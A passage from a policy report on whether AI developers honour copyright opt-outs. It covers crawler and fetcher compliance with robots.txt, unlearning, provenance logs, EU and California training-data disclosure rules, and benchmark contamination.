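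Members' views may also be a poor guide to what non-members think. Members are more likely to be professionals who want income from licences, while non-members include hobbyists, retired authors and people who dislike collecting societies. According to the EU Council's questionnaire, societies and rightholders disagreed about extended licensing in four countries. A society could test its claim to speak for non-members by tracing a random sample of them, explaining the proposed licence and asking whether they would withdraw. If most said they would, the society would have little justification for extending the licence to the rest.

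## Whether opt-outs are honoured and what honouring them costs

An owner who refuses still depends on other people to honour the refusal. Suppose the novelist adds a reservation to her website in March. A crawler may ignore it, or a developer may find the same stories on a magazine's site. The developer may already have a copy from February, or may download an older collection that contains one. A model trained on the stories last year will go on working as before.

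Researchers have mostly studied crawlers, because anyone who runs a website can observe their visits. Later failures to honour opt-outs happen inside companies, where outsiders can observe much less.

### Crawlers that gather training data

Besides surveying artists, Liu and colleagues set up their own web servers, disallowed crawlers in robots.txt and recorded which ones fetched the pages anyway. Six crawlers obeyed, including those of Amazon, Apple, Anthropic and Common Crawl. ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, did not. Meta's training crawler obeyed but was slow to pick up changes to the file, so it may keep fetching a site's pages for a while after the site opts out.

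Most of the artists in the survey didn't trust AI companies to respect robots.txt, so these results are better than they expected. But the test only covers crawlers that identified themselves and happened to visit, and a company that meant to ignore opt-outs would have little reason to identify its crawler.

Compliance also depends on the file's instructions. Hutiri and colleagues cite a study of bots on 36 websites over 40 days, in which bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and many rarely checked the file at all. AI bots complied more than search engines' crawlers but less than the bots that marketing firms use to study search rankings. The lower compliance with strict instructions is discouraging for opt-outs, because a site that refuses AI training usually gives the strictest one, which is to stay away completely. However, some of the apparent violations came from impostors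 using the name of a well-behaved crawler, so a website's owner who relies on its log can blame the wrong company.

### Fetches made to answer a question

Chatbots also look up pages to answer users' questions as they ask them. The program that does this, called a fetcher, copies the page, but the page need not enter a training set. In the five countries that Lawenda studied, between 45 and 93 per cent of refusals applied to training only, so many sites that refuse training have not objected to fetchers. But many of the figures people quote about ignored opt-outs cover fetchers, or combine them with training crawlers.

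The best-known figures come from TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots and so has an interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work. According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit's report on the first half of 2026 found that about 15 per cent of the fetchers it identified reached pages that European sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the sites that named them.

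TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page, including requests from companies that have openly said robots.txt may not apply. OpenAI dropped its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow the file in December 2025, arguing that a person had asked for the page. Perplexity and Google take the same view of their fetchers, while Anthropic says that all its bots obey the file. So TollBit's 15 per cent measures how often publishers don't get what they asked for, even when the company broke no promise. The categories are also uncertain, since TollBit lists Bytespider as a fetcher and Liu and colleagues list it as a training crawler.

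Independent tests of whether ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt have produced conflicting results. Liu and colleagues found that it did. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues found that it fetched disallowed pages from their own server and from other people's websites, at a time when OpenAI still promised compliance. Search Engine World found that ChatGPT was one of three assistants out of 12 that obeyed, but this was based on a single round of manual tests on one site.

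The most recent evidence comes from *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran two websites between September and November and logged every request. They saw no sign that OpenAI's or xAI's fetcher read robots.txt, while Anthropic's had nearly always read it in the hour before requesting a page. Both websites allowed everyone, so neither OpenAI nor xAI ignored a refusal in this test. But a fetcher can't follow a file it hasn't read, unless another of the company's crawlers has read it first. The result also fits OpenAI's change of policy.

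| Program | Collects pages for | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | Obeyed (Liu and colleagues) |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | A public archive that developers use for training | Obeyed (Liu and colleagues) |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training or answers, depending on the source | Disobeyed (Liu and colleagues; TollBit) |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Answers | Obeyed (Liu and colleagues), disobeyed (Cui and colleagues; TollBit), didn't read the file (Chen and colleagues) |
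| Claude-User (Anthropic) | Answers | Read the file (Chen and colleagues) |
| xAI's fetcher | Answers | Didn't read the file (Chen and colleagues) |

Some fetchers are hard to refuse because they don't identify themselves. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary web browser and typically sends six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks in all. A site can't name it in robots.txt and could easily mistake it for several readers. Liu and colleagues tested 23 crawlers from smaller companies that build assistants, and 20 never fetched robots.txt.

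Fetchers also make up a growing share of AI traffic. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports TollBit data in which training crawls fell by about 15 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits to look up answers rose by about 33 per cent. If that continues, the overall rate at which AI bots ignore refusals could rise even if every training crawler obeys them.

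### Blocking instead of asking

Website owners can also refuse to send the page, but many don't, even after objecting in robots.txt. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that 13 per cent of the sites in its sample disallowed training crawlers in robots.txt and 7 per cent disallowed fetchers. But 62 per cent of the sites that disallowed a fetcher still sent it the page. Their owners may not know how to block it, or may have assumed that the robots.txt rule was enough.

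A block works against any bot the server recognises, whether or not the bot's operator respects robots.txt. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers and fetchers by default on pages with advertisements in domains that newly join its network. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare also applies the strictest relevant rule to crawlers that gather pages for both search and training, such as Googlebot and Bingbot. A customer who blocks training may therefore also block Google's search crawler.

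A publisher that doesn't trust Google to respect Google-Extended can make certain by blocking Googlebot, but it risks losing the readers who come from search. Cloudflare wants companies to run a separate crawler for each purpose, which would solve this problem, but companies don't have to do this.

### Copies on other sites

A novelist's robots.txt file doesn't protect a magazine's copy of her story. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a law paper, calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it stops only direct scraping.

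Some opted-out content reaches training data because of the site owners' own settings. Cui and colleagues examined 582,281 robots.txt files and found 1,583 sites that fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler but let Common Crawl copy everything. The academic publisher Elsevier was among those that blocked OpenAI and Google but allowed Common Crawl. The researchers also checked 98 sites whose written terms forbid AI training. None blocked all 13 relevant crawlers, and 18 allowed all of them. FineWeb, a large public training set made from Common Crawl's archive, contained 197,151 pages from 75 sites with such terms.

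Those pages could have reached FineWeb without any crawler disobeying robots.txt. European courts have not settled whether written terms count as machine-readable, so it is unclear whether anyone ignored a valid reservation.

Web content can also reach chatbots through search engines. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 20 invented websites that gave each visiting bot different made-up facts. If Google's crawler read that Alice came from New York and another bot read that she came from Los Angeles, a chatbot's answer would show whose copy it had used. Ten of the 18 chatbots tested repeated facts that only the crawlers of Google, Microsoft or Brave, a smaller search engine, had seen.

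The researchers then took half of the sites offline and told all bots to stay away from the other half. One and two weeks later, 12 of the 18 chatbots still gave answers containing material from both groups, so they could still use pages that no longer existed. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped using both. Two weeks is short, though, and a search engine may not have updated its copy by then.

This experiment tested live answers, not training, but a developer who gets training pages from an intermediary faces the same problem. The intermediary's copy doesn't change when the owner posts a refusal, so somebody has to check whether the owner has since refused.

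### Data that developers already have

Common Crawl's crawler stays away from sites that block it, and Lawenda's finding that lists based on Common Crawl omit many such sites supports this. But a block only affects new crawls. Common Crawl began building its archive long before site owners worried about language models, and older copies of sites that now block it remain there unless Common Crawl deletes them.

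It is disputed whether Common Crawl removes articles when publishers ask. The Atlantic's *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (2025) reports that Common Crawl told publishers it was removing their articles, although the archive's files showed no sign of deletions since 2016. Common Crawl's director told the magazine that the file format was meant to be permanent. Common Crawl denied that it had lied to publishers. Even a complete deletion from the archive would leave the copies that developers had already downloaded and the training sets that others had made from them.

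Opt-outs made after a dataset is published are easier to honour if the dataset contains links rather than copies of pages. LAION's image datasets contain web addresses, so a developer has to download the pictures itself. Liu and colleagues explain that the developer's software reads ai.txt, a file designed by the company Spawning, as it downloads each picture, so an owner can change her mind even after somebody has put her work in a dataset. The file has no effect if the developer has already downloaded the picture or never checks ai.txt.

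Hutiri and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large collection of pictures and captions. That number should be read with caution because it includes notices that only say who owns a photograph. Almost any professional photograph could carry such a notice, so it isn't a reservation. An explicit request not to scrape is much stronger evidence that a dataset's makers ignored what an owner wanted.

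Developers have also promised tools that would cover a work wherever it appears. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, which would let creators identify their works and say whether OpenAI could use them. OpenAI planned to have it ready by 2025 but missed that date. Such a tool would help the novelist with copies on other people's sites, but she would have to register with every developer that offered one.

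### Whether refused text ends up in models

Cui and colleagues tested whether models had been trained on text from sites that had opted out. They chose 14 sites that blocked the crawlers associated with these models, and collected sentences that a Google search found on at most one page. They then gave each model a sentence and asked for the next one. If a model produced it almost word for word, they inferred that the model had been trained on the article.

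The researchers found 305 close matches across four commercial models, or about 4 per cent of attempts, with each model given 1,796 sentences. But their instructions included words from the correct answer and told the model to use them. A good model given most of the words in a sentence can sometimes put them in the right order without having read the sentence before. Three models with public weights produced 83 close matches under a different procedure. That evidence is firmer because the researchers had tested the procedure on a model whose training data they knew and found no false matches.

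The experiment is better evidence that refusals came too late than that companies ignored them. All the sentences dated from before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI only announced its training crawler that August. A company may have copied the articles before their publishers refused, or got them from Common Crawl, so the matches don't show that a crawler disobeyed.

### Removing a work from a trained model

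Removing a story from a model is much harder than removing it from a dataset, where somebody can find the story and delete it. During training, the story slightly changes a huge number of weights, and everything the model learns afterwards builds on those changes. The model also learns many of the same words, phrases and plots from other books. Nobody can identify which part of the finished weights came from the story.

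The only sure way to remove a story from a trained model is to train the model again without it. That could cost the developer millions of dollars to honour the objection of one author who earns a few euros from a licence, and another author might object a week later. The developer could instead act on all the objections together when it trains its next model, which is roughly what Norway's agreement requires for withdrawals, but the old model would stay in use until then.

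Researchers have looked for a cheaper solution, called machine unlearning. Typically, they train the finished model a little more so that it does badly on the text they want removed and well on everything else. The model may then stop repeating the text, but it may still retain it.

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that compressing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They used quantization, a routine method that saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. Models that had gone through unlearning designed to preserve their other abilities retained 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge on average, and 83 per cent after compression to four bits per weight. Such unlearning changes the weights only slightly, and rounding erases many of those changes. Anyone who compresses a downloaded model to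 run it on a cheaper computer could undo the deletion by accident.

A company that runs its own chatbot can instead check its answers against the novelist's stories and block any long match before the user sees it. That might prevent copyright infringement in the output, but it doesn't undo the training, and it won't catch answers that draw on her plots without repeating her sentences.

### What no outside study can observe

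A website's log records that a crawler fetched a page, but not whether the company then trained on it. This is a basic problem for opt-outs like Google-Extended, which has no crawler of its own. Google's ordinary crawlers can still fetch a page that is opted out, but Google promises not to train on it. The log would look the same if Google broke that promise. Apple's equivalent, Applebot-Extended, works the same way, which is why Liu and colleagues couldn't test either of them.

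They also point out that owners can't verify companies' assurances about pages collected for search or answers. A page that a chatbot looks up might become training data if the company trains on its users' conversations. OpenAI has separate crawlers for search and training, but says it may use a single crawl for both purposes when a site allows both, so an owner who knows which crawler visited may still not know why.

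Outsiders also can't see what companies buy from data brokers, whether they check for new refusals before training, or whether they later delete pages they fetched by mistake. The compliance studies measure crawlers' behaviour reasonably well, but the novelist refused to let her stories be used for training, and she mostly has to take the developer's word on whether they were.

### What it costs a developer to comply

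Checking for opt-outs takes little effort. Anthropic's fetcher reads a site's robots.txt within a second before its first request for a page and then reuses the rules, and a training crawler can do the same. The possible disadvantage for the developer is having to train without the excluded text.

Applying a refusal to older data takes somewhat more work, but researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre did it for Apertus, a model they released in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They checked which sites refused AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from older crawls. EU law probably doesn't require this removal for copies that a developer lawfully made before the refusal. They also left some words in each passage out of what the model was trained to predict, so that it would be less likely to repeat long stretches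 of text.

The method needs the web address of every page. It also works site by site, so a copy of a refusing newspaper's article could stay in the data if it appeared on a site that hadn't refused. Still, the method shows that developers can honour refusals that come after the crawl but before training.

Apertus is far behind the best commercial models, but the makers of those models had far more money and computing power. For a fairer comparison, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 1.5 billion parameters, on data with and without the sites that refused AI crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* calls the difference in performance the "data compliance gap". For refusals in force in January 2025, the gap in general knowledge was close to zero, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the researchers left out major publishers.

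A model can learn general facts from any of the thousands of pages that repeat them, but the results of a clinical trial may appear only in one publisher's journals. Fan and colleagues suggest that developers could add high-quality copyrighted sources late in training for specialised uses. A company could then train mainly on open data and buy licences for the few collections it needs.

The near-zero gap might not hold for much larger models, which learn more from rare pages, or for later years, if more sites refuse. It also seems to conflict with the Norwegian Mímir experiment, in which adding newspapers and books improved models trained from scratch. But Mímir doubled the amount of text, and Norwegian has much less text online than English, so missing newspapers are far harder to replace.

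If the gap is that small, developers lose little by honouring refusals, which weakens their case for a rule that would abolish opt-outs. It also weakens the bargaining position of owners who hope to sell licences. A general newspaper that refuses training may find that no developer needs its text enough to pay for it.

### Which sites drop out

Average scores can hide changes in what a model learns from, and the sites that refuse are not a random selection. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues of web collections used for training. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text restricted by robots.txt rose from almost nothing to more than 5 per cent. Among the best-maintained sites, more than a quarter of the text was restricted.

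The same pattern appears across the wider web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, whose 2025 study Lawenda cites, found that 10.6 per cent of the million most popular sites completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Lawenda, whose own count includes small and obscure sites, found refusals of any kind on at most 3.8 per cent of the sites on any national list.

The difference is largest in news. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation. Of the reputable sites with such a file, 60.0 per cent refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23 per cent in September 2023. The greater popularity of reputable sites doesn't fully explain the gap. A plausible reason is that reputable newspapers pay for reporting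 and hope to sell it, while people who run misinformation sites want their stories to spread as widely as possible.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The sample contained 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites with a valid robots.txt file. If a developer dropped every site that refused any AI crawler, about 1,270 reputable sites and 450 misinformation sites would remain. The misinformation sites' share would rise from 13 to 26 per cent:

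| | Before refusals | After refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable news sites | 3,179 | About 1,270 |
| Misinformation sites | 493 | About 450 |
| Misinformation sites as a share of the total | 13% | 26% |

These are shares of the study's sample, not of the whole web, and they count sites rather than words. Some sites refuse one company and allow another. Developers also filter their data for quality and can remove misinformation sites. A model trained on what remains won't necessarily repeat twice as many false stories. But the developer has to do more filtering to get the same mixture, and filtering can't replace the missing reporting.

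The timing of refusals could cause a different distortion. A developer that respects them only in new crawls can keep newspaper articles from before 2023, but has to rely more on other sources for recent events. If it also applies them to old data, as the makers of Apertus did, it gives owners more of what they asked for, but loses the newspapers for every year and is left with less good journalism.

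Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals come from online shops whose platform refuses by default, and losing thousands of product descriptions hardly affects a language model. But Lawenda warns that the defaults of a few platforms change how much text is available in smaller languages. A blogging platform with the same default would remove prose that is far more useful for training.

A developer can fill some of these gaps by paying for a licence, as Norway's library did for newspapers. This could bring back reputable newspapers that won't let developers train on their articles for free but would accept a fee, though not those that object to AI training at any price.

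## What records each regime leaves about training data

To check whether a developer honoured her refusal, the novelist needs a record that somebody made at the time. Suppose she put a story on her website in 2021, added a reservation in March 2025, and suspects that a developer copied the story that summer. The developer could have recorded any of these details:

| Level of provenance | Example entry | What it can settle |
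|---|---|---|
| Source list | "Common Crawl", or the name of her website | Whether her story might be in the data |
| Document identifier | The web address of the story | Whether the developer collected that page |
| Content hash and date | `9f2c…e1`, 14 July 2025 | Which version it copied, and whether she had already refused |
| Licence terms | "No licence; robots.txt refuses training" | Whether it had permission |
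| Processing history | "Menu removed; kept one of three copies" | Whether the story survived filtering |
| Order and weight | "Used twice, in batches 41,200 and 88,950" | Whether the model trained on it, when and how often |

A content hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing even one comma produces a completely different code, so matching hashes show that two people have exactly the same text. The hash of a magazine's lightly edited copy of a story therefore won't match the hash of the original.

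A log of every document in a training set needs little storage. A set of 10 trillion tokens might contain 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. At 200 bytes per entry, enough for an address, a hash, a date and a licence code, the log would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. But the developer has to start the log before cleaning the data, while each text still has its address, and the five default rules differ in whether they give the developer a reason to do that.

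### What each rule makes someone write down

| Rule | What someone has to write down | What can go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, through individual contracts | What the owner delivered, at what price and on what terms | Which of the delivered works the developer trained on |
| Extended collective licence | Members, withdrawals and payments, and as much about use as the payment formula needs | With a lump sum, every individual use |
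| Exception with reservation | Refusals | Which works developers copied |
| Statutory licence or levy | The developer's revenue, or the works used if payment depends on them | With a share of revenue, every individual use |
| Free use | Nothing, though American developers have reason to keep receipts | Everything else |

Under the reservation rule, the record of refusals is on the owner's server. When she edits robots.txt, the new version replaces the old one, so by the time of a dispute she may have no evidence of what the file contained in July 2025. A careful developer would save a copy of the file with the pages it fetched, but Article 4 doesn't require this, and a developer that ignored refusals would be saving evidence against itself.

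A contract is better evidence of what a developer was permitted to use than of what it used. If a newspaper group delivers five million articles and the developer discards two million as duplicates or as too short to be useful, the contract still covers all five million.

A collecting society needs usage data only as detailed as its payment formula requires. A fee of €4 per work requires a list of works, while Norway's equal shares require only a list of newspapers. Users must pass on the relevant information they have, but they can't pass on what they never recorded. In the Council of the European Union questionnaire, stakeholders in several countries also complained that some online services refuse to share the data needed to calculate fair payment to press publishers.

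Wolters Kluwer suggests building standard tools for licensing and for logging use by borrowing from online advertising, where automated systems handle billions of tiny transactions a day. The technology would probably transfer well enough, but a developer that pays a lump sum has no interest in an accurate count of uses. In advertising, both sides want an accurate count because advertisers often pay each time an advert appears.

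### What the law makes developers disclose

In the EU, most of what outsiders can read about training data comes from the AI Act's public summaries. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a different level of detail for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
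| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one, with a link if there is one | The names of smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which media | The licensors, works and terms |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Crawled pages | Its crawlers, the dates, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and the addresses of pages |
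| User data | Which of its products the data came from | Almost everything else |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, if they are on the market | The generated texts |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that the developer used. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens from public datasets, the threshold is 300 billion. At 130,000 tokens per book, Books3, the pirated collection of almost 200,000 books, would come to about 26 billion tokens, so the developer wouldn't have to name it.

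The list of domains would be more useful to authors. The magazine that published the novelist's story might well be on it, though her own small website probably wouldn't. If a domain isn't listed, the Commission recommends that developers tell its owner, on request, whether they scraped it, but this is voluntary.

Developers have to disclose the least about licensed data. The Commission reasons that the rightholders already know about the contract because they are parties to it. That is true of a newspaper group, but a non-member covered by an extended licence has signed nothing and may never have heard of the collecting society. The template counts collecting societies' licences as licensed data, so she could learn from the summary only that the developer has licensed some text. An extended licence could therefore leave her with less public information about her work than if a crawler had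 taken it, unless the society itself publishes more.

Academics who campaigned for such laws thought of data disclosures as nutrition labels for AI, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). A food label gives fairly exact amounts, whereas the Commission's template accepts three very broad ranges for the amount of training data. A developer that trained on 11 trillion tokens of text ticks the same box as one that trained on 100 trillion. Open Future, which had proposed its own blueprint for the template, criticises these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

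The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an inadequate summary of training data. The Commission's AI Office will not check whether a provider used particular works.

Signatories to the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to adopt a copyright policy, respect paywalls and rights reservations when they crawl, avoid known pirate sites, limit infringing output, and name a contact for complaints. None of these commitments requires a log of the works used in training, though authors can direct questions to the contact.

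California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists these topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Developers must also state whether the datasets contain copyrighted material. Any large collection of web pages does, so an author can't learn from this statement whether the datasets include her work. The law sets no penalty of its own, and California would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

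### What developers have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four EU summaries and a similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI had apparently published none. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the researchers' group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, had found 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but don't have one.

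The threat of fines evidently prompted providers to publish summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began, although a summary is due when a model goes on the market. The threat has had less effect on what the summaries contain. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version. Each version is a dated snapshot of the web, so a website owner who knew the version could check whether it contained her pages.

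OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) is typical. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and gives no version or date for it. Where the template asks for a list of domains, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". To the question of whether it has commercial licences from rightholders, OpenAI answers "Other" and explains that it enters into "broad partnerships". The novelist can establish from this summary only that her story might be in the data.

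OpenAI also discloses that it generated training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. If the novelist's story reached GPT-6 Astra only through one of those models, even a complete log of GPT-6 Astra's own training data would have no entry for it. She would need the older model's records too, but the tracker lists two versions of GPT-5.6 as having no summary.

The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness, using up to 242 questions that one researcher answers and another checks. These are some of the grades in its tracker:

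| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative (first Apertus models) | A | A+ |
| Bria AI (Bria 3.2) | B+ | A+ |
| Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | C+ | C |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 5) | C | D+ |
| Microsoft (Phi-4) | D | F |

Microsoft received its F for the January document, which it had not labelled as an AI Act summary. Asked about the data it used, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

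The grades are best read as a measure of how well each company filled in the form. A summary with a low grade may still be lawful, because the researchers count optional fields as mandatory and chose the weights themselves. Even a high grade doesn't mean that an author can find her work in the summary. Bria AI, which makes image generators, trained only on licensed data, and Blankvoort and colleagues point out that the template requires relatively little information about such data. The largest companies have more lawyers but also face more lawsuits, and they score far lower than small projects with open data.

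The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates large developers out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that training data remained among the most opaque subjects, particularly how companies acquire it. The December 2025 edition came out before AB 2013 took effect and before the EU could fine anyone, so it is a baseline for judging both laws and doesn't show that they failed.

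Orr doubts that more detail of the same kind would help much, because a list of what a dataset contains doesn't explain why its makers chose it. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers prioritise pages, and research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. This matters a great deal to someone studying bias, but the novelist's question is simpler, and an entry with an address and a date would answer most of it.

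Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the European Commission had used its new powers for the first time to demand information from leading AI developers, including on copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't name the companies.

### Records that are wrong

More detail is only useful if it is accurate. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their creators and compared the original licences with the labels on popular hosting sites. Its audit, first published in 2023, found that the sites gave no licence for more than 70 per cent of the datasets. When they did give one, it was wrong more than half the time, and often more permissive than the creator intended.

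Licence labels are easy to get wrong. Someone may upload a copy of a dataset and pick a licence from a menu, and someone else may then combine it with ten other datasets and keep the label. Even a correct label may cover less than it seems to, because the maker of a dataset can license their own selection and notes but not the newspaper articles inside it. A developer that copied these labels into its log would, in good faith, be recording permissions it didn't have. A useful log entry would also state who gave the permission and how the developer checked.

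The dates in these records can also be confusing. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives its crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, and GPTBot, the only crawler it names, dates from 2023. According to Popular AI, OpenAI dates the start of its data collection to around 2018 in its California disclosure. There may be an innocent explanation, such as old copies of pages that OpenAI got from someone else. But an author can't rely on either date to tell whether OpenAI copied her story before or after she refused.

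### Presuming use when the records are missing

The Danish Expert Group on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence wants commercial developers to disclose four things about each work:

- its title or another identifier, such as a book's ISBN
- its source, ideally the exact web address
- the date and time of collection
- how the developer ensured that it had lawful access

This corresponds to the first three levels of provenance, except for the hash, and part of the fourth. Developers could instead let rightholders search the training data for their own works. If a developer does neither within a reasonable time, the group wants the law to presume that the developer used the rightholder's works unless the developer proves otherwise.

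The European Parliament went further in a resolution on 10 March 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer, it called for full transparency duties and a rebuttable presumption of infringement where developers don't meet them. Article 4 makes some uses lawful, so a court that presumes only that the developer used the novelist's story still has to decide whether the exception covered the copying. If the court presumes infringement, the developer must show either that it never used the story or that it was entitled to. To show it was entitled, it would need the robots.txt file as it stood on the day of the copy. The resolution isn't law, and the Commission would have to propose legislation.

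Either presumption would change what a developer gains by keeping records. Suppose 100 authors each claim €1,000, and the developer unlawfully used works by 40 of them. At present, perhaps 5 of the 40 can prove infringement from the model's output, so the developer pays €5,000. If it has kept a log and a court orders it to hand the log over, it pays €40,000. Keeping no log can therefore save it €35,000, which fits Orr's observation that copyright lawsuits have encouraged secrecy. Under a presumption of infringement, a developer without a log would lose to all 100 authors and pay €100,000. With a log it would still pay €40,000, so the log would save it €60,000.

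A developer could respond by keeping a false log. Requiring the developer to publish a hash of the whole log on the day training began would make the log harder to falsify afterwards, because any later change would produce a different hash. The hash wouldn't reveal works that the developer had left out from the start.

The presumption would be hardest on developers who build on other people's models. The National Library of Norway can show which newspapers it used, but it cannot prove what data Google used to train the underlying Gemma model. A fair rule would let the library answer only for its own training and direct other claims to Google.

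Members of the Danish group disagreed about when the presumption should apply. The Danish Chamber of Commerce and Danish Industry would limit it to developers that fail to publish an adequate AI Act summary. Since those summaries needn't list works, a developer could escape the presumption without disclosing anything about the novelist's story. The Danish Media Association would apply it to all developers, however transparent. Developers would then still need a log to defend themselves, but would have less reason to disclose it before a lawsuit. The group's own version gives developers the strongest incentive to disclose, because those that answer authors' requests avoid the presumption.

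### Trade secrets and closed archives

Developers' main objection to disclosure is that it helps their competitors. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) reports. The company argues that the law compels it to speak and takes its trade secrets, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to disclose. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. According to Popular AI, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

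xAI's argument has little force for Common Crawl, which nearly everybody uses. It is stronger for an obscure source that a company took trouble to find, and strongest for the proportions in which a developer mixes its data, which it may have worked out through expensive experiments. The Commission's template already lets developers keep the exact mix to themselves. The novelist doesn't need it anyway, because she only wants to know about her own stories. The Danish group's search tool would let her check without giving anyone the whole list. A competitor could still learn something by running thousands of searches, so a developer could reasonably ask for proof of ownership.

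Licensed archives have the clearest permission but can be the hardest training data for outsiders to inspect. Anyone can download Common Crawl and look for a page in it, but a publisher that sells access to its archive doesn't want copies passed around, and Norway's agreement stops the library from giving its newspaper corpus to companies. The library could let auditors search the corpus on the library's computers and take away only the results. It could also publish a hash of every article, which would let auditors find exact copies but not edited ones. Collecting societies and developers would do best to agree on such access when they negotiate the licence, because a society that has promised publishers a closed archive may later need their permission to let auditors in.

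## Whether provenance records help to detect contamination

An auditor with access to a training corpus could check a developer's test scores as well as its use of copyrighted works. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and many of those questions are on the web. If a crawler collects them, the model may learn the answers in training, a problem researchers call contamination, and its score will then overstate how well it handles new questions.

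### What contamination does to a score

Suppose a share c of a benchmark's questions was in the training data. If the model answers a share A of those correctly, and a share B of the rest, its overall score S is:

S = cA + (1 − c)B

With c = 0.2, A = 0.95 and B = 0.60, the score is 0.19 + 0.48 = 0.67. If the model would have scored 0.60 overall without contamination, contamination has added seven percentage points. Another model with an uncontaminated score of 0.64 is better at the task but ranks lower.

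Searching the training data shows only how much of a benchmark is contaminated, and high contamination doesn't always inflate the score. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimated that 52 per cent of Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real search queries, was contaminated, with virtually no effect on performance. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, it estimated 95 per cent contamination and a gain of 26 to 41 points, depending on the model. Contamination may have little effect because a leaked question can appear without its answer, as *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) points out, or because the model may have learned the same fact from many other pages.

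Comparing scores on questions copied around the web with scores on other questions can also mislead, because the copied questions may be easier. Rewriting the questions gives a fairer comparison. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that the model's training data included most question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts. Anthropic altered 100 questions or charts so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. The model did better on the altered versions, so memorised answers had probably not helped it much. Anthropic couldn't do the same for MMMU-Pro, another contaminated benchmark, and left that score out.

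The formula also assumes that a leaked question affects only the model's answer to that question. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers added questions from one science benchmark to the training data, and scores on several benchmarks changed.

### Searching the training data

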